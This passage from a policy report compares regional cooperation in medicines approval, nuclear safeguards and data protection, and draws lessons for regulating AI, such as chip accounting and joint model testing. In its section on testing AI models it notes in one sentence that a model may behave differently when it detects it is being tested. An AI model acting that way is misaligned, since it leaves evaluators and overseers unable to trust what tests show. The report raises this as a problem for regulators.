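As of October 2026, 34 of the AU's 55 members had ratified the treaty (allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026)). Because the AU chose a treaty instead of a binding regulation, the other 21 governments could stay out. Those that joined have kept their licensing powers. The agency's director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, wrote in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that ending fragmented approval does not mean replacing national regulators or removing sovereignty. The agency will therefore rely on national regulators to act on its opinions, and the East African record suggests that its success will depend on how quickly they do so.

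The Gulf states began central drug registration in 1999. A company can submit one dossier to the Gulf Health Council in Riyadh, and the national regulators share the assessment and decide together. Regional approval does not replace national registration, so the company still has to deal with each country's health authority before selling the drug there. The Gulf also has joint purchasing, which Africa mostly lacks. The six states buy many medicines for public hospitals through common tenders, which gives companies a commercial reason to want regional approval.

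ASEAN's joint assessment procedure dates from 2017 and is the loosest of these arrangements. Regulators that want to take part review the same dossier together, then each makes its own decision. Only a few products have gone through. ASEAN has done better with the narrower task of inspecting drug factories. In 2009 its members signed an agreement to accept one another's inspections, provided the inspecting agency meets a common standard. It is easier to trust a neighbour to inspect a factory against a checklist than to judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its side effects.

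### When one country goes first

EU law lets a member state temporarily allow an unlicensed medicine to fight the spread of a disease, without waiting for the EU's shared assessment. Britain used that power on 2 December 2020 to authorise the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19. Britain had left the EU but still followed EU medicines law until the end of that year. EMA recommended the vaccine on 21 December, and the Commission licensed it the same day.

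A nineteen-day delay was short for a review that served some 450 million people, though it mattered at the height of a pandemic. Hungary broke further from the common procedure in January 2021, when it approved Russia's Sputnik V and a Chinese vaccine from Sinopharm, neither of which EMA ever recommended. Hungary wanted doses sooner than the EU's joint purchases could supply them, and its own regulator was free to reach a different view of the evidence. Most other member states waited for EMA. The common procedure survived because few governments wanted to take responsibility for a vaccine that their neighbours' experts had not cleared.

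### From regional rules to global guidelines

Regional cooperation also helped to produce the standards that regulators now use worldwide. In the 1980s the European Community was harmonising its members' requirements for testing medicines as part of building the single market, which showed that countries with different scientific traditions could agree on what counts as evidence. In April 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States met in Brussels and founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. Because the Community's twelve members had already settled many of their differences, the talks could proceed among three parties instead of fourteen.

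The Council's working groups draft a guideline on a technical subject, such as how long to test a drug's stability. Each regulator consults on the draft at home. Once the members agree on a final text, each applies it under its own law, but the Council cannot punish a regulator that does not. Its best-known product, the Common Technical Document of 2000, is a standard layout for the dossier. Before then, companies had to rearrange the same data for each major market.

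The guidelines then spread to blocs that had no part in founding the Council. *Evaluation of the effectiveness and efficiency of the East African community*, a study of drug companies' views, reports that East African regulators adopted application requirements in the common format in 2014, drawing on the Council's guidelines. ASEAN has its own version of the dossier. Joint assessment would hardly be possible without a shared format, since two agencies cannot divide up a file if they want different things in it. But the influence has mostly run one way, with rich regions and their drug industries writing the early guidelines and African and Southeast Asian regulators adapting them. Blocs such as the East African Community and ASEAN now attend as observers, who can speak but not vote.

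### Testing AI models the same way

A drug company goes through this process because it cannot legally sell its product otherwise. The application triggers the review, puts the burden of proof on the company and gives it a reason to answer 159 days' worth of questions. None of the four blocs requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, though the EU does impose other duties on the largest ones. One European application also replaces 27 national ones for a drug company, whereas a joint AI assessment would at present add an obligation for developers without replacing any.

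The supply of data is better, but only partly comparable to that in medicines regulation. Leading developers run safety tests and publish some of the results when they release a model. Drug companies must follow agreed rules for running trials, and inspectors can visit the clinics, whereas AI developers have much more freedom to choose their tests and what to publish. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

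AI regulators also lack an agreed standard of proof. After decades of work through the Council and its members, drug companies know roughly what evidence regulators will accept that a pill lowers blood pressure, but nobody has settled how much evidence would show that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. Two safety institutes could test the same model in good faith and reach different conclusions because one was better at drawing out its abilities. Until they agree on methods, they have little reason to recognise one another's tests, let alone share a single opinion.

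Speed is another obstacle, because a frontier developer may replace a model in less time than even EMA's fast track takes. EMA's handling of changes to approved medicines may be a better guide than its initial review. In 2025 it began assessing 1,284 major changes, while it received only 105 applications for new medicines. Small changes need much less scrutiny. An AI regulator could similarly review a new model family once in depth and then examine only updates that add significant abilities. It would need a rule for deciding which updates are significant. That is harder to judge in advance for AI than for medicines, because a developer can make an unchanged model far more capable by connecting it to new tools.

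The hours calculation also changes, because it assumed that all ten agencies could do the review themselves, and most governments cannot test a frontier model at all. If only one of the ten could, it would spend 20,000 hours on 100 models, and the other nine countries would have no assessment of their own. A joint review would take more work, at 50,000 hours, but it would give those nine countries knowledge they did not have. The EU is best placed to do this, since its AI Office, the Commission unit for general-purpose AI, has technical staff. ASEAN would have to rely on Singapore much as East Africa relies on Tanzania, and it would need a way to pay for Singapore's time.

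Finding independent experts would be harder for AI than for medicine. EMA applies a three-year cooling-off period to experts who have worked for a drug company, and it checks their declarations of interest. In 2025 it found errors in 46 of 934 declarations from new experts. An AI regulator that copied the three-year rule would exclude many of the best testers, because so many of them gained their experience at AI companies, but without such a rule people might doubt its verdicts.

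Local checks might well be more useful for AI than for medicines, where a second reading of a drug dossier often adds nothing new. A model's safeguards can be weaker in languages that are scarce in its training data, so an agency in Nairobi or Bangkok could spend twenty hours testing in Swahili or Thai and find failures that a European team would miss.

AI regulators could most easily copy the part of the medicines system that monitors drugs after approval. EMA runs a database of suspected side effects, which received more than 1.7 million reports in 2025. From these and other sources it reviewed 1,201 possible warning signs, and its safety committee examined 60 in depth. Twenty-six led to changes in the information given to doctors and patients. A bloc could build something similar for AI incidents without licensing models, and ASEAN's planned AI safety network could run it without the power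 to punish. Developers would still need a reason to report. For drug companies, that reason is the licence. A company that sells in Europe has to report serious side effects wherever they occur, so 64% of the reports in EMA's database come from outside the EU and its three partner countries.

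## Mutual inspection in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A government that secretly wanted a nuclear bomb would gain by hiding plutonium, so other countries need a way to check its reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out safeguards across most of the world. Two regional inspectorates work alongside it, one in the EU and one shared by Argentina and Brazil.

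### How inspectors account for plutonium

A plant operator declares the plant's design and lists all the nuclear material on the site. The operator then records every delivery and shipment, reports them to the inspectors, and measures the whole stock at regular intervals. The inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, count containers, and weigh and test some of them with their own instruments. They also put seals on containers and cameras in stores so that they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved material.

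The main calculation is the material balance:

*Unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The European Nuclear Society defines *material unaccounted for* as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the books. If a plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, its books show 110 kg. If the operator then measures only 108.5 kg, 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. That is less than a fifth of the 8 kg that the IAEA (2022) treats as a significant quantity. A state with 8 kg of plutonium might be able to make a bomb.

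A gap of 1.5 kg need not mean theft, because nobody can measure plutonium exactly and some of it sticks to pipes and filters. If each of the four figures has a random error of 1%, the errors combine to about 1.6 kg, so a gap of this size is unremarkable. If the errors are 0.5%, they combine to about 0.8 kg, and a plant with no theft would show a gap this large only about once in twenty balances. Repeated gaps are more suspicious, since losing 1.5 kg a month for six months would add up to 9 kg, about four times what random errors of 1% would explain. The total error grows slowly because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so errors in the stocktakings between the first and the last cancel out.

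The method works less well in large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with an uncertainty of 1%, could lose 80 kg without anyone being able to prove it from its accounting records. That is ten significant quantities, so inspectors at such plants depend heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence.

### Euratom

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in March 1957. Its members today are the EU member states, and the European Commission runs its inspections. The six founders were short of energy and wanted nuclear power, but the United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, would export it only for civilian use and only if it could be sure where the material went. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, gives this as the main reason for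 Euratom's safeguards in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The safeguards were also meant to keep West Germany from building a bomb.

Euratom's inspectors have unusually strong rights. The Commission consults a member state once, before an inspector's first assignment there. After that, the inspector may at any time enter the places where operators handle nuclear material, see the records and question the staff. National officials may accompany the inspector but may not delay the inspection. If anyone refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. The Commission announces most inspections in advance, though it does not have to. It carried out 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021.

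Operators report directly to the Commission, and their governments cannot intervene. The Commission can warn an operator that breaks the rules, withdraw special benefits, put the plant under outside administration or take away its nuclear material. It imposed sanctions in eight cases between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings, and in 1990 it put the German company Advanced Nuclear Fuels under administration. These powers cover France's civil plants, even though France has nuclear weapons, but not material it has set aside for defence.

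The global system came later, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. During the negotiations, Soviet diplomats objected to letting Euratom alone inspect its members, because Western allies would then be inspecting one another. Euratom's members did not want to give up a system that already worked. In 1973 they reached an agreement with the IAEA that kept both inspectorates. Under it, the IAEA must make its own measurements but also take account of Euratom's work and avoid unnecessary duplication.

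In practice, the IAEA and Euratom duplicated a lot of work. At plants with less sensitive uranium, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, to watch the Euratom inspectors at work. At plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two formed joint teams, which often repeated the same tasks. In April 1992 the heads of the two sides agreed on a New Partnership Approach, based on the principle of "one job, one person". They now share laboratories, instruments and training, and equipment replaces some visits, but each side still draws its own conclusions.

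Some friction remains between the IAEA and Euratom. The IAEA may give only 24 to 48 hours' notice of a random inspection that Euratom has to join, so Euratom keeps inspectors on stand-by. The IAEA also increasingly assesses each state as a whole, whereas Euratom deals mainly with operators. Mildenstein urges caution about applying the one-person principle without Euratom's involvement, though as a Commission employee she has an interest in protecting its role.

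Euratom is designed to check operators' declarations and does not routinely look for undeclared material or activities. The IAEA had the same weakness until 1991, when inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared plants. An additional protocol, in force in the EU since 2004, lets the IAEA visit many more places, sometimes with less than two hours' notice, and take environmental samples. On one such visit, its inspectors found nuclear material that an operator had written off as used up or thrown away. The IAEA took no enforcement action, but the European Commission, which had the legal power to punish the operator, issued a warning in 2021.

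### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had far less reason to trust each other than Euratom's founders did. In the 1970s and early 1980s, military governments ran both countries, and each country developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they regarded as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same in 1987.

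The two governments gradually became more open with each other. Each told the other about its enrichment programme before announcing it publicly. In 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, invited Brazil's president, José Sarney, to visit the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney returned the invitation the next year. In 1990 they agreed to set up a common accounting system, and on 18 July 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro, to run it.

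ABACC's main method is cross-inspection. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and vice versa, so the inspectors come from the country a violation would threaten most. Because national authorities lend these specialists to ABACC, each country's regulators may learn how the other runs its plants.

Outsiders still wanted a check of their own, since two neighbours might agree to overlook each other's violations. In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which opened all the nuclear plants in both countries to IAEA inspection. As in Europe, the two inspectorates coordinate their visits but reach separate conclusions. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes frequent planning meetings with the IAEA and the national authorities. The four parties' liaison committee met for the 24th time on 3 November 2026.

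ABACC reports that in 2025 it had 98 inspectors, 75 facilities under safeguards and 45 surveillance cameras, and carried out 119 inspections. That is about one and a half per facility. In October 2026 it trained ten new Argentine inspectors.

It is hard to say how much ABACC contributed to peace between the two countries. They had settled a dispute over the use of the Paraná river in 1979, and both had elected civilian governments by the time it was founded. ABACC probably did more to make the reconciliation last than to bring it about. It has kept working for 35 years, through governments that disliked each other, and neither country has built a nuclear weapon.

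Two disagreements with the IAEA have tested the arrangement. In one, Brazil covered the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant with panels in 2004, saying it had to protect its technology. IAEA inspectors wanted a better view, and later that year the two sides agreed on partial access that kept the machines hidden. Inspectors can check an enrichment plant by measuring the uranium that goes in and comes out, so they do not always need to see every machine.

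The dispute over naval fuel is more difficult. Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine, whose fuel would spend months at sea inside a reactor with a secret design, where inspectors could not count it. The Quadripartite Agreement allows special procedures for such fuel, but Brazil and the IAEA have to agree on them, and Brazil opened formal talks in 2022. Critics fear a precedent that would let other states take enriched uranium out of inspectors' sight by calling it naval fuel. Brazil says that its fuel would remain subject to verification. According to a statement to the IAEA's board on the agency's safeguards report for 2025, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, consultations with states planning naval propulsion were continuing. ABACC cannot settle the matter, because the governments most worried about the precedent are outside South America.

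### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Many more countries belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones, where neighbours promise not to make, acquire, test or station nuclear weapons. The Southeast Asian and African treaties also ban dumping radioactive waste, and the African one bans attacks on nuclear plants. A regional body oversees each zone's treaty, but the inspectors mostly come from the IAEA. Latin America's treaty originally let its regional agency, OPANAL, carry out special inspections, but in 1992 the members voted to leave these to the IAEA.

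The IAEA also handled the hardest case in Africa. South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then checked its records against its stock of enriched uranium. African governments opened their own treaty for signature only in 1996, and the 28 ratifications it needed took another thirteen years.

The zones also have protocols in which the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members.

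| Zone | Opened for signature | Regional body | Main inspector | Recognised nuclear powers not bound by the protocol, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | OPANAL | IAEA, with ABACC in Argentina and Brazil | None |
| Southeast Asia | 1995 | Commission of foreign ministers | IAEA | All five |
| Africa | 1996 | African Commission on Nuclear Energy | IAEA | United States (signed but not ratified) |

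India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them, but the protocols are not open to them.

ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* explains why the nuclear powers have not signed the treaty's protocol. The zone includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, whose limits are unclear in the South China Sea. The nuclear powers also worry about the passage of nuclear-powered ships and about a rule that would stop them from firing nuclear weapons from inside the zone at targets outside it. ASEAN attributes the delay to reservations from Russia, France and the UK, while NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)* attributes it mainly to American and French objections.

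ASEAN used to want all five nuclear-weapon states to sign together. In 2023 it agreed to consider letting them sign individually, provided they had no reservations. In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister said that China would sign as soon as the documents were ready, according to Newswav's *Individual nuclear weapon states invited to sign SEANWFZ*. Russia had also indicated that it was ready, and the United States was still reviewing the treaty. ASEAN's leaders again welcomed signatures without reservations in May 2026, GMA News reported. In July the zone's commission was still discussing the matter, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs Participates in the Meeting* (2026). After thirty years of consensus among its members, ASEAN still has no way to bind the countries that have the weapons.

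Governments have been trying to create a Middle East zone for even longer. The subject has been on the UN General Assembly's agenda since 1974, according to Egypt's *Establishment of a nuclear-weapon-free-zone in the region of the Middle East*. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted a resolution calling for the zone as part of a package that extended the treaty indefinitely. In 2010 they asked for a conference on the zone by 2012. A Finnish diplomat consulted the region's governments in 2013 and 2014 without success, and the 2015 review of the treaty broke down over how to convene the conference, as Rauf recounts.

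The General Assembly then called for a conference every year until the region agreed on a treaty. The first took place in November 2019, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on nuclear- and WMD-free zone in the Middle East*. In November 2025, 22 member states and four observers attended the sixth (UNIDIR's *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone*), but Israel has stayed away from the process. The General Assembly's latest resolution in favour of the zone passed by 173 votes to three, with three abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

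The main dispute over a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East is about what should come first. Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, wants peace and recognition before it discusses a zone, while Egypt and other Arab states want to deal with the weapons first. Argentina and Brazil had an easier bargain because neither had a bomb and their programmes were at similar stages, so each gave up about as much as the other. They had also improved their relations before they created a joint inspectorate. In the Middle East, no regional organisation includes Israel, Iran and the Arab states. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency.

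### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Computing power is the usual candidate for an AI equivalent of plutonium. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. A handful of companies design and make them, and the data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could draw up a material balance. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships out 5,000 and ends with 114,200, then 800 are missing. Chips have serial numbers, so inspectors would not have to allow for the measurement errors that make plutonium accounts hard to interpret.

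To judge whether 800 missing chips matter, a regulator would need its own version of the 8 kg rule. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 800 chips would take about a year to reach that total. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, because training methods keep improving, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. If developers needed two-thirds less computation each year to reach the same ability, then after two years about 90 chips could do the same training in a year. Nuclear safeguards rules can become outdated too. The European Commission (2025) replaced Euratom's 2005 reporting rules after an evaluation found that they had gradually become less effective, mostly because of technological progress and changes in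 the nuclear sector.

A more serious problem is that people can misuse chips without moving them. Plutonium accounting works because a bomb-maker has to take material out of the store, which leaves a gap in the accounts. A company could train a dangerous model on chips that never left their declared racks, and no chips would be missing from the accounts. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing by examining power use, logs or the computations themselves. Developers would resist this to protect trade secrets, which is much the same reason Brazil gave for hiding its centrifuges from inspectors.

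A finished model is even harder to track, because anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy them and leave the original in place. A material balance can show that plutonium is missing, but it would not show that a model had been copied. Counting chips is therefore useful mainly before and during training, and much less useful once a developer has released an open-weight model.

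Some checks used in nuclear safeguards have counterparts for AI chips. A chip can answer a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the signal, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. This would help inspectors find smuggled chips, much as seals help them notice missing plutonium.

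Most blocs, however, have few chips to inspect. Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, and China has the second most. The EU has some, and Malaysia and Singapore host a growing number for foreign companies, but Africa has very few. Euratom and ABACC worked among states that had nuclear material on their own territory. The closest AI equivalent of ABACC's members, Argentina and Brazil, is the United States and China, two rivals that both have large AI data centres, but they share no bloc.

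AI also lacks a global inspector, although some proposals for a global AI agency take the IAEA as their model. Regional nuclear inspection won outsiders' trust partly because the IAEA was checking too. The IAEA has kept working while diplomacy on nuclear weapons has stalled. It applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, the third failure in a row, according to RSIS's *The 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*. A regional AI inspectorate would have no global body checking alongside it, and members competing to attract data centres might be tempted to inspect one another less strictly.

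Euratom's origin suggests that a regional inspectorate might still be possible in the Gulf. Euratom's first members accepted safeguards largely because their American supplier insisted, and the United States now controls exports of the most advanced AI chips. It could ask Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are filling new data centres with those chips, to inspect each other's sites. Inspections could confirm that the chips were still where they should be, but would reveal little about what customers were using them for.

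## Market access and transfer agreements in data protection

The United States could insist on nuclear safeguards in Europe because Europe wanted American uranium. A bloc that makes little of what it regulates can instead set terms as a customer. The EU has done this most thoroughly with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as a search history or a phone's location. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 and covers firms anywhere in the world that sell to people in the EU or track what they do there.

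EU data protection rules can spread abroad without a treaty. Foreign firms follow them to keep their customers in Europe, and foreign governments pass similar laws so that companies in their countries can receive European data without extra legal work.

### Why a firm might apply one bloc's rules everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named the first of these patterns in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). If global firms find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere, EU rules spread abroad without other governments agreeing to them. Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) sets out five conditions for this.

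To influence foreign firms, the bloc needs a market too valuable for them to abandon. The EU's rules on recyclable parts barely affected American carmakers, which sold almost no cars there, but Japanese and Korean carmakers sold many there and adjusted. The bloc also needs regulators with the expertise to write rules and the power to punish violations, and it must prefer strict rules, because a firm that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too. The rules must cover something that cannot move away. Consumers stay in Europe regardless of its laws, but a heavy tax on financial trades would send the trading elsewhere.

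Bradford's last condition is that the firm must find it hard to keep different standards in different places. The law can make this impossible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal failed worldwide, although American authorities had cleared it, because companies cannot merge in only some countries. The difficulty can also be technical, and Bradford's example is Google, which had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe. Separate versions can also cost too much, which is why Dow brought all its chemicals into line with EU law. Wages, by contrast, are easy to separate, so a company can pay a European minimum in Europe and much less elsewhere.

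To see how these conditions interact, suppose a firm earns €500 million a year in a bloc before paying €200 million to comply with the bloc's rules. It keeps €300 million, so it stays. Running a separate version for the bloc would cost another €150 million a year, while extending the rules to all its customers would cost another €100 million, so it extends them and keeps €200 million. If it earned only €150 million in the bloc, it would lose money by complying, so it would leave.

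The full condition for staying is therefore stricter than it looks:

*Earnings in the bloc > cost of complying + the cheaper of a separate version and a worldwide extension*

With these costs, the firm needs to earn more than €300 million to stay in a market, so it would leave one worth €250 million even though that would cover the €200 million compliance bill.

| Case (€ million a year) | Left after a separate version | Left after extending worldwide | Best choice |
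|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 500 | 500 − 200 − 150 = 150 | 500 − 200 − 100 = 200 | Extend worldwide |
| Earns 500, but the rules also cost it 300 in income elsewhere | 150 | 500 − 200 − 400 = −100 | Separate version |
| Earns 250 | −100 | −50 | Leave |
| Earns 150 | −200 | −150 | Leave |

The second row matters a good deal for advertising companies because privacy rules reduce what they earn from each user. Applying European rules in countries that do not require them can therefore cost these companies much more than running two systems.

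The model also provides the best argument for acting as a bloc. If the firm earned €50 million in each of eleven countries, none of them could impose these rules alone, because the firm would leave. Together they would be worth €550 million, and the firm would stay. At least seven would have to act together, since six would bring in exactly €300 million and leave the firm with no profit. The EU can bind its members with a single regulation, whereas ASEAN would need eleven national laws.

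Besides complying, splitting or leaving, the firm can stay and break the rules. Whether that is profitable depends on how quickly and heavily regulators punish violations.

### From complaint to fine

If a woman in Madrid thinks a company is misusing her data, she can complain to the Spanish regulator. But if the company has its European headquarters in Dublin, the Irish Data Protection Commission leads the case. Under this arrangement, called the one-stop shop, a company deals with one authority instead of 27. Ireland leads for Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, and Luxembourg leads for Amazon.

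The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds vote. Its ruling binds the lead authority, which then issues the decision. The company can challenge the decision in the courts of the lead authority's country. For a large company, the maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

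The most recent big case took about eight years. Consumer groups from several countries complained about Google's use of location data, some as early as 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its inquiry in February 2020 and fined Google €403 million on 21 September 2026. It found that Google had processed location data unlawfully, kept it too long and not properly explained what it was doing. The inquiry covered only the period up to 4 February 2020, which ended more than six years before the decision.

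The fine is about 0.1% of the annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. If a firm could save €200 million a year by ignoring the rules, as in the model, it would have saved €1.6 billion over the eight years before a fine of this size arrived. A fine that takes this long is a weak deterrent, though the calculation exaggerates the incentive to ignore the rules. The regulator also ordered Google to comply within six months, and Google had already changed several practices during the case.

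It may be weaker still, because companies have to pay Irish fines only after a court confirms them. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the Data Protection Commission had levied a total of about €4.5 billion by September 2026 and companies had paid barely €20 million, which is less than half of one percent.

The largest fines under the GDPR include:

| Company | Fine | Authority and year | Subject |
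|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €1.2 billion | Ireland, 2023 | Sending Europeans' data to the United States |
| Amazon | €746 million | Luxembourg, 2021 (annulled 2026) | Targeted advertising |
| TikTok | €530 million | Ireland, 2025 | Access to Europeans' data from China |
| Instagram (Meta) | €405 million | Ireland, 2022 | Children's data |
| Google | €403 million | Ireland, 2026 | Location data |

Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the Amazon fine in March 2026. It confirmed most of the violations but found that the regulator, the CNPD, had not assessed whether Amazon acted deliberately or negligently, or whether the penalty was proportionate, as EU case law requires (PPC Land, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice made clear only in 2023, two years after the fine, that regulators must show fault. Amazon did bring its data processing into line, according to the CNPD (2026). In August 2026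 the CNPD's president said it was preparing a new decision with the other EU authorities but could not say when it would be ready (RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026)).

A single authority would probably have been more lenient than the group. In 2021, Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other authorities objected, and after the Board's ruling the fine was €225 million. In the 2023 Meta case, Ireland did not want to impose a fine, but the Board required one. Ireland has many jobs and substantial tax revenue to protect because these companies have their European headquarters there. The national authorities can overrule a lenient authority because they vote on the outcome, but they have no equally good remedy when an authority is slow.

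Much of the delay came from differences in national procedure. Authorities had their own rules on which complaints to accept, when to hear the company and what to show the complainant, and these differences undermined the one-stop shop, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. A new regulation harmonises the procedure. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to propose a decision, with up to 12 more for the hardest cases, and the authorities can close simple complaints early. They will also share an electronic file, an idea from Parliament's position, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*. The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 but covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, as the law firm Matheson explains. The first 15-month deadlines will fall in the summer of 2028, ten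 years after the GDPR took effect, and the court stage will come after that.

The EU is considering looser rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The member states rejected that change, and the position they agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition but would let companies use sensitive data to train AI models under new safeguards (White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The campaign group noyb called these changes massive loopholes for AI. The governments also preferred national portals to a single EU portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which suggests that they might resist a central register of AI incidents too. Parliament has no position yet, and its talks stopped after a split in the largest political group, according to *Digital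 Omnibus*, published by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

Bradford wrote in 2014 that the greatest check on the EU's regulatory power would come from inside the EU, as resentful member states took powers back. In this case the Commission wanted to relax the rules, and member states' governments stopped part of the change.

### Adequacy decisions

The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU, since a company could otherwise avoid the rules by moving its servers. The simplest legal basis for sending data abroad is an adequacy decision, the European Commission's finding that another country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. The Commission examines the country's privacy law, its regulator and its government's access to data. The country's protection has to be essentially equivalent to the EU's, but its law need not copy the GDPR word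 for word. The Commission reviews each decision at least every four years and can withdraw it.

Without an adequacy decision from the European Commission, each exporter must arrange its own legal safeguard, usually the Commission's standard contract clauses, and check whether the law in the receiving country would allow the recipient to comply. A multinational with a legal department can manage this, but it is hard for a small call centre in Nairobi looking for European clients.

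The European Commission can reward countries that align with EU data protection law with an adequacy decision, but few have received one. It issued its first decisions in 2000, and by early 2026 it had approved about sixteen countries and territories, including Argentina, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Brazil. None belonged to the African Union, ASEAN or the GCC, though Kenya began talks in 2024.

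Governments, like firms, can keep different rules for domestic and foreign data. To win its adequacy decision in 2019, Japan added stricter rules that apply only to data arriving from Europe. Japanese companies could keep handling domestic data under existing Japanese law.

### Transfers to the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Commission has never found the country as a whole adequate. Instead it has approved three schemes under which American companies promise to follow certain principles. The first, Safe Harbor, began in 2000. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks showed how much data American intelligence agencies could collect, and an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. Its replacement, the Privacy Shield, lasted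 from 2016 until the court struck it down in July 2020. Both times the court held that American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts.

For the next three years there was no scheme. Companies mostly kept sending data under contract clauses, and Meta received its €1.2 billion fine for doing so without fixing the problem the court had found. The current scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, began in July 2023. Under an order President Biden signed in 2022, American agencies may collect only what is necessary and proportionate, and Europeans can take complaints to a new Data Protection Review Court. More than 2,800 American companies had joined the framework by late 2024.

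Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Data Privacy Framework. He sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity, according to *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025). The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It judged the framework on the facts of 2023, so it did not consider later events such as the Trump administration's dismissal of most members of the board that oversees American surveillance. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 to the Court of Justice, which had rejected both earlier schemes. The Commission is due to evaluate the framework again in 2027, according to Euronews (2025).

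Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls the EU-US Data Privacy Framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. The American side rests on an executive order, which a president can quickly revoke. The EU has enough market power to make American companies sign up to privacy principles, but in 25 years it has not persuaded Congress to change surveillance law in a way that would settle the dispute over data transfers.

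### What other regions have built

The AU, ASEAN and the Asia-Pacific economies have each produced something for cross-border data, and the Gulf states have legislated separately.

| Region | Instrument | Dates | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Malabo Convention, a treaty | Adopted June 2014, in force June 2023 | 15 of 55 members when it took effect |
| ASEAN | Model contract clauses, voluntary | Approved January 2021 | No public count |
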